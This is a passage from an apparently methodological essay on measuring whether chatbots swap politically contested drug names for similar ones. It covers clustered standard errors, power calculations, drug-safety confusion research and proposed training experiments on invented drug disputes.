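Suppose the study has 100 contested pairs and 100 control pairs, with 20 answers for each, and finds substitution rates of 6% and 4%. That gives 2,000 answers per group. If they were all independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 2,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0069

The gap of 0.02 is about 2.9 times that, well beyond the usual threshold of 1.96.

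But answers about the same pair are not independent. A model that confuses two drugs in one phrasing is more likely to confuse them in another. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per pair and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same pair. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, to 0.0117. The gap then falls to about 1.7 standard errors, so a result that looked clear could be due to chance.

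The same formula shows what would help:

| Pairs per group | Answers per pair | Answers per group | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |

Doubling the number of answers barely helps, and even unlimited answers about the same 100 pairs would bring the gap to only about 2.1 standard errors. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over 400 pairs does better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, a study would need about 270 pairs per group with 20 answers each, or about 520 pairs per group with five. The second option needs half as many answers but almost twice as many fact sheets, which take people time to write. With only five answers per pair, the researchers would also have to assign each pair a random selection of directions, phrasings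 and search settings.

Treating related answers as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a free software package, corrects for this by resampling whole groups of related answers, and can estimate how many questions a study needs. Miller also advises against lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get more consistent results, because this changes the behaviour under study.

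Comparing each contested pair with its own control can recover some precision if the matching works. If the substitution rates of matched pairs had a correlation of 0.3, the gap in the original example would be about 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.7.

Pairs may not be independent either. Mifepristone could be paired separately with levonorgestrel, misoprostol and ulipristal, and all three pairs would belong to the same dispute. If 100 contested pairs came from only 20 disputes, the study would have closer to 20 independent observations than 100. According to research cited in *GYROval*, the usual corrections for this need at least about 50 independent groups to be reliable. The best-known American controversies might not include enough separate disputes, so the study would probably have to cover other countries.

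### What drug safety offers as a model

Pharmacists face a similar problem. In the United States, roughly one prescription in a thousand results in the wrong drug, usually because two names look or sound alike. Drug-safety researchers have spent years recording these mix-ups and trying to predict them.

The *List of Confused Drug Names* (2023), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), collects pairs of similar names from ISMP's safety bulletins and from lists that it and the FDA maintain. Pharmacies use it to decide which drugs need safeguards, such as printing the drug's purpose on the prescription or requiring staff to type at least five letters to search for a drug. Some labels capitalize the differing letters, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAZINE.

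The list could supply control pairs for contested drugs with similar names, but not for most of the others. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, have similar names but different uses. Levonorgestrel and mifepristone have similar uses but different names. The list would be more useful as a template for a public list of chatbots' swaps. Recording both the entity asked about and the substitute would provide the information that election audits leave out.

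Drug-safety researchers have also checked whether laboratory errors predict errors in pharmacies. In *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues tested 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians on 77 drug names. They made each name hard to see, hear or remember, then asked the participants to type it and to pick it from a menu. Names with more errors in these tests also tended to have more errors in a national pharmacy chain. The correlation was 0.50, so the tests accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the pharmacy errors.

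A study of chatbots should make the same comparison. Researchers could check whether the entities with the highest substitution rates in the experiment are also substituted more often in real conversations that users have agreed to share. Without that check, a high rate might only mean that the test questions were unusual. As in the pharmacy study, the experiment could make the task harder to produce enough errors to analyse, for example by turning off search and reasoning.

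Lambert and colleagues tested individual names because one name can be mistaken for several others. Hydroxyzine, for example, gets confused with hydralazine, Thorazine and hydrochlorothiazide. A contested drug might likewise have a low substitution rate with each of five neighbours but a worrying rate overall. The pair-by-pair experiment is suited to finding the cause of swaps, but measuring how risky it is to ask about mifepristone requires adding up its swaps with every neighbour.

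### Training a model on an invented dispute

Even a well-matched study can't rule out a difference that nobody thought to measure. A stronger test would assign political dispute at random. Researchers would invent 200 pairs of drugs, write documents about them, and train small models on those documents mixed with ordinary text. A random half of the pairs would be politically contested in one model's documents, and the other half in a second model's. Any difference due to the names or the drugs would then cancel out.

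The documents could come in four versions (with invented numbers):

| Version | Surrounding text | Mentions of each drug | Statements of each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Senators argue about a ban | 1,000 | 100 |
| Commercial | Companies argue about a patent | 1,000 | 100 |
| Neutral | Pharmacists describe the drugs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Political, fewer facts | Senators argue about a ban | 1,000 | 20 |

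Every version would also have the same number of documents that mention both drugs. If the political version caused more swaps than the neutral one, frequency and co-occurrence couldn't be the reason. The commercial version would show whether politics matters or whether any argument has the same effect. The last version would test the idea that political coverage repeats a drug's name without explaining what the drug does.

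Every statement about the drugs would have to be true within the invented world. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia text in which one name consistently replaced another. Given the true and false versions of a paragraph, the models preferred the true one only 46% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. If the political documents contained more mix-ups than the neutral ones, the models would probably learn them, and the experiment would measure copying instead of salience.

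Researchers could also edit real text. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the next batch of training documents for partly trained OLMo 2 models, then continued training. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, the models became less likely to learn it. Yet accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the batch. The models' knowledge of other facts barely changed. Co-occurrence in recent text is therefore only one cause of what a model learns.

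Researchers could use the same approach to replace political articles about mifepristone with medical ones that are equally long and mention the same drugs equally often. Finding enough suitable articles would be hard. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often countries appeared, they had to choose different passages, which could mean less text about US politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar. A change in the model's behaviour might then come from the new subject matter. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from repeated runs on identical data, so a single pair of models would not be enough.

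Cost is less of an obstacle than it was, because several experiments can share one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments in a single run, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together the experiments changed only 1.8% of the training text, and a test for interference between them found very little. One experiment added facts about fictional entities and adjusted how often they appeared until the model learned them. An experiment on political salience couldn't make that adjustment, because it has to keep frequency fixed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered only 25% of the questions about the fictional entities correctly. A model that knows so little would make many mistakes out of ignorance, so the invented facts would have to appear often enough for the model to learn both groups well.

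A positive result would show that a dispute can cause swaps, but not that it does so in current chatbots. Small models have less capacity to keep entities distinct, and a few thousand documents about invented senators are much simpler than decades of argument about abortion. Chan and colleagues found that their small models and OLMo-2 32B went through the same stages of learning in the same order, so small experiments can sometimes predict how larger models behave. But they couldn't alter OLMo-2 32B's training data to test the cause. The experiment would also leave out safety training, which comes later and may make answers about sensitive drugs more alike. To include it, researchers would have to give both versions of the model the same safety training and ask the questions again.
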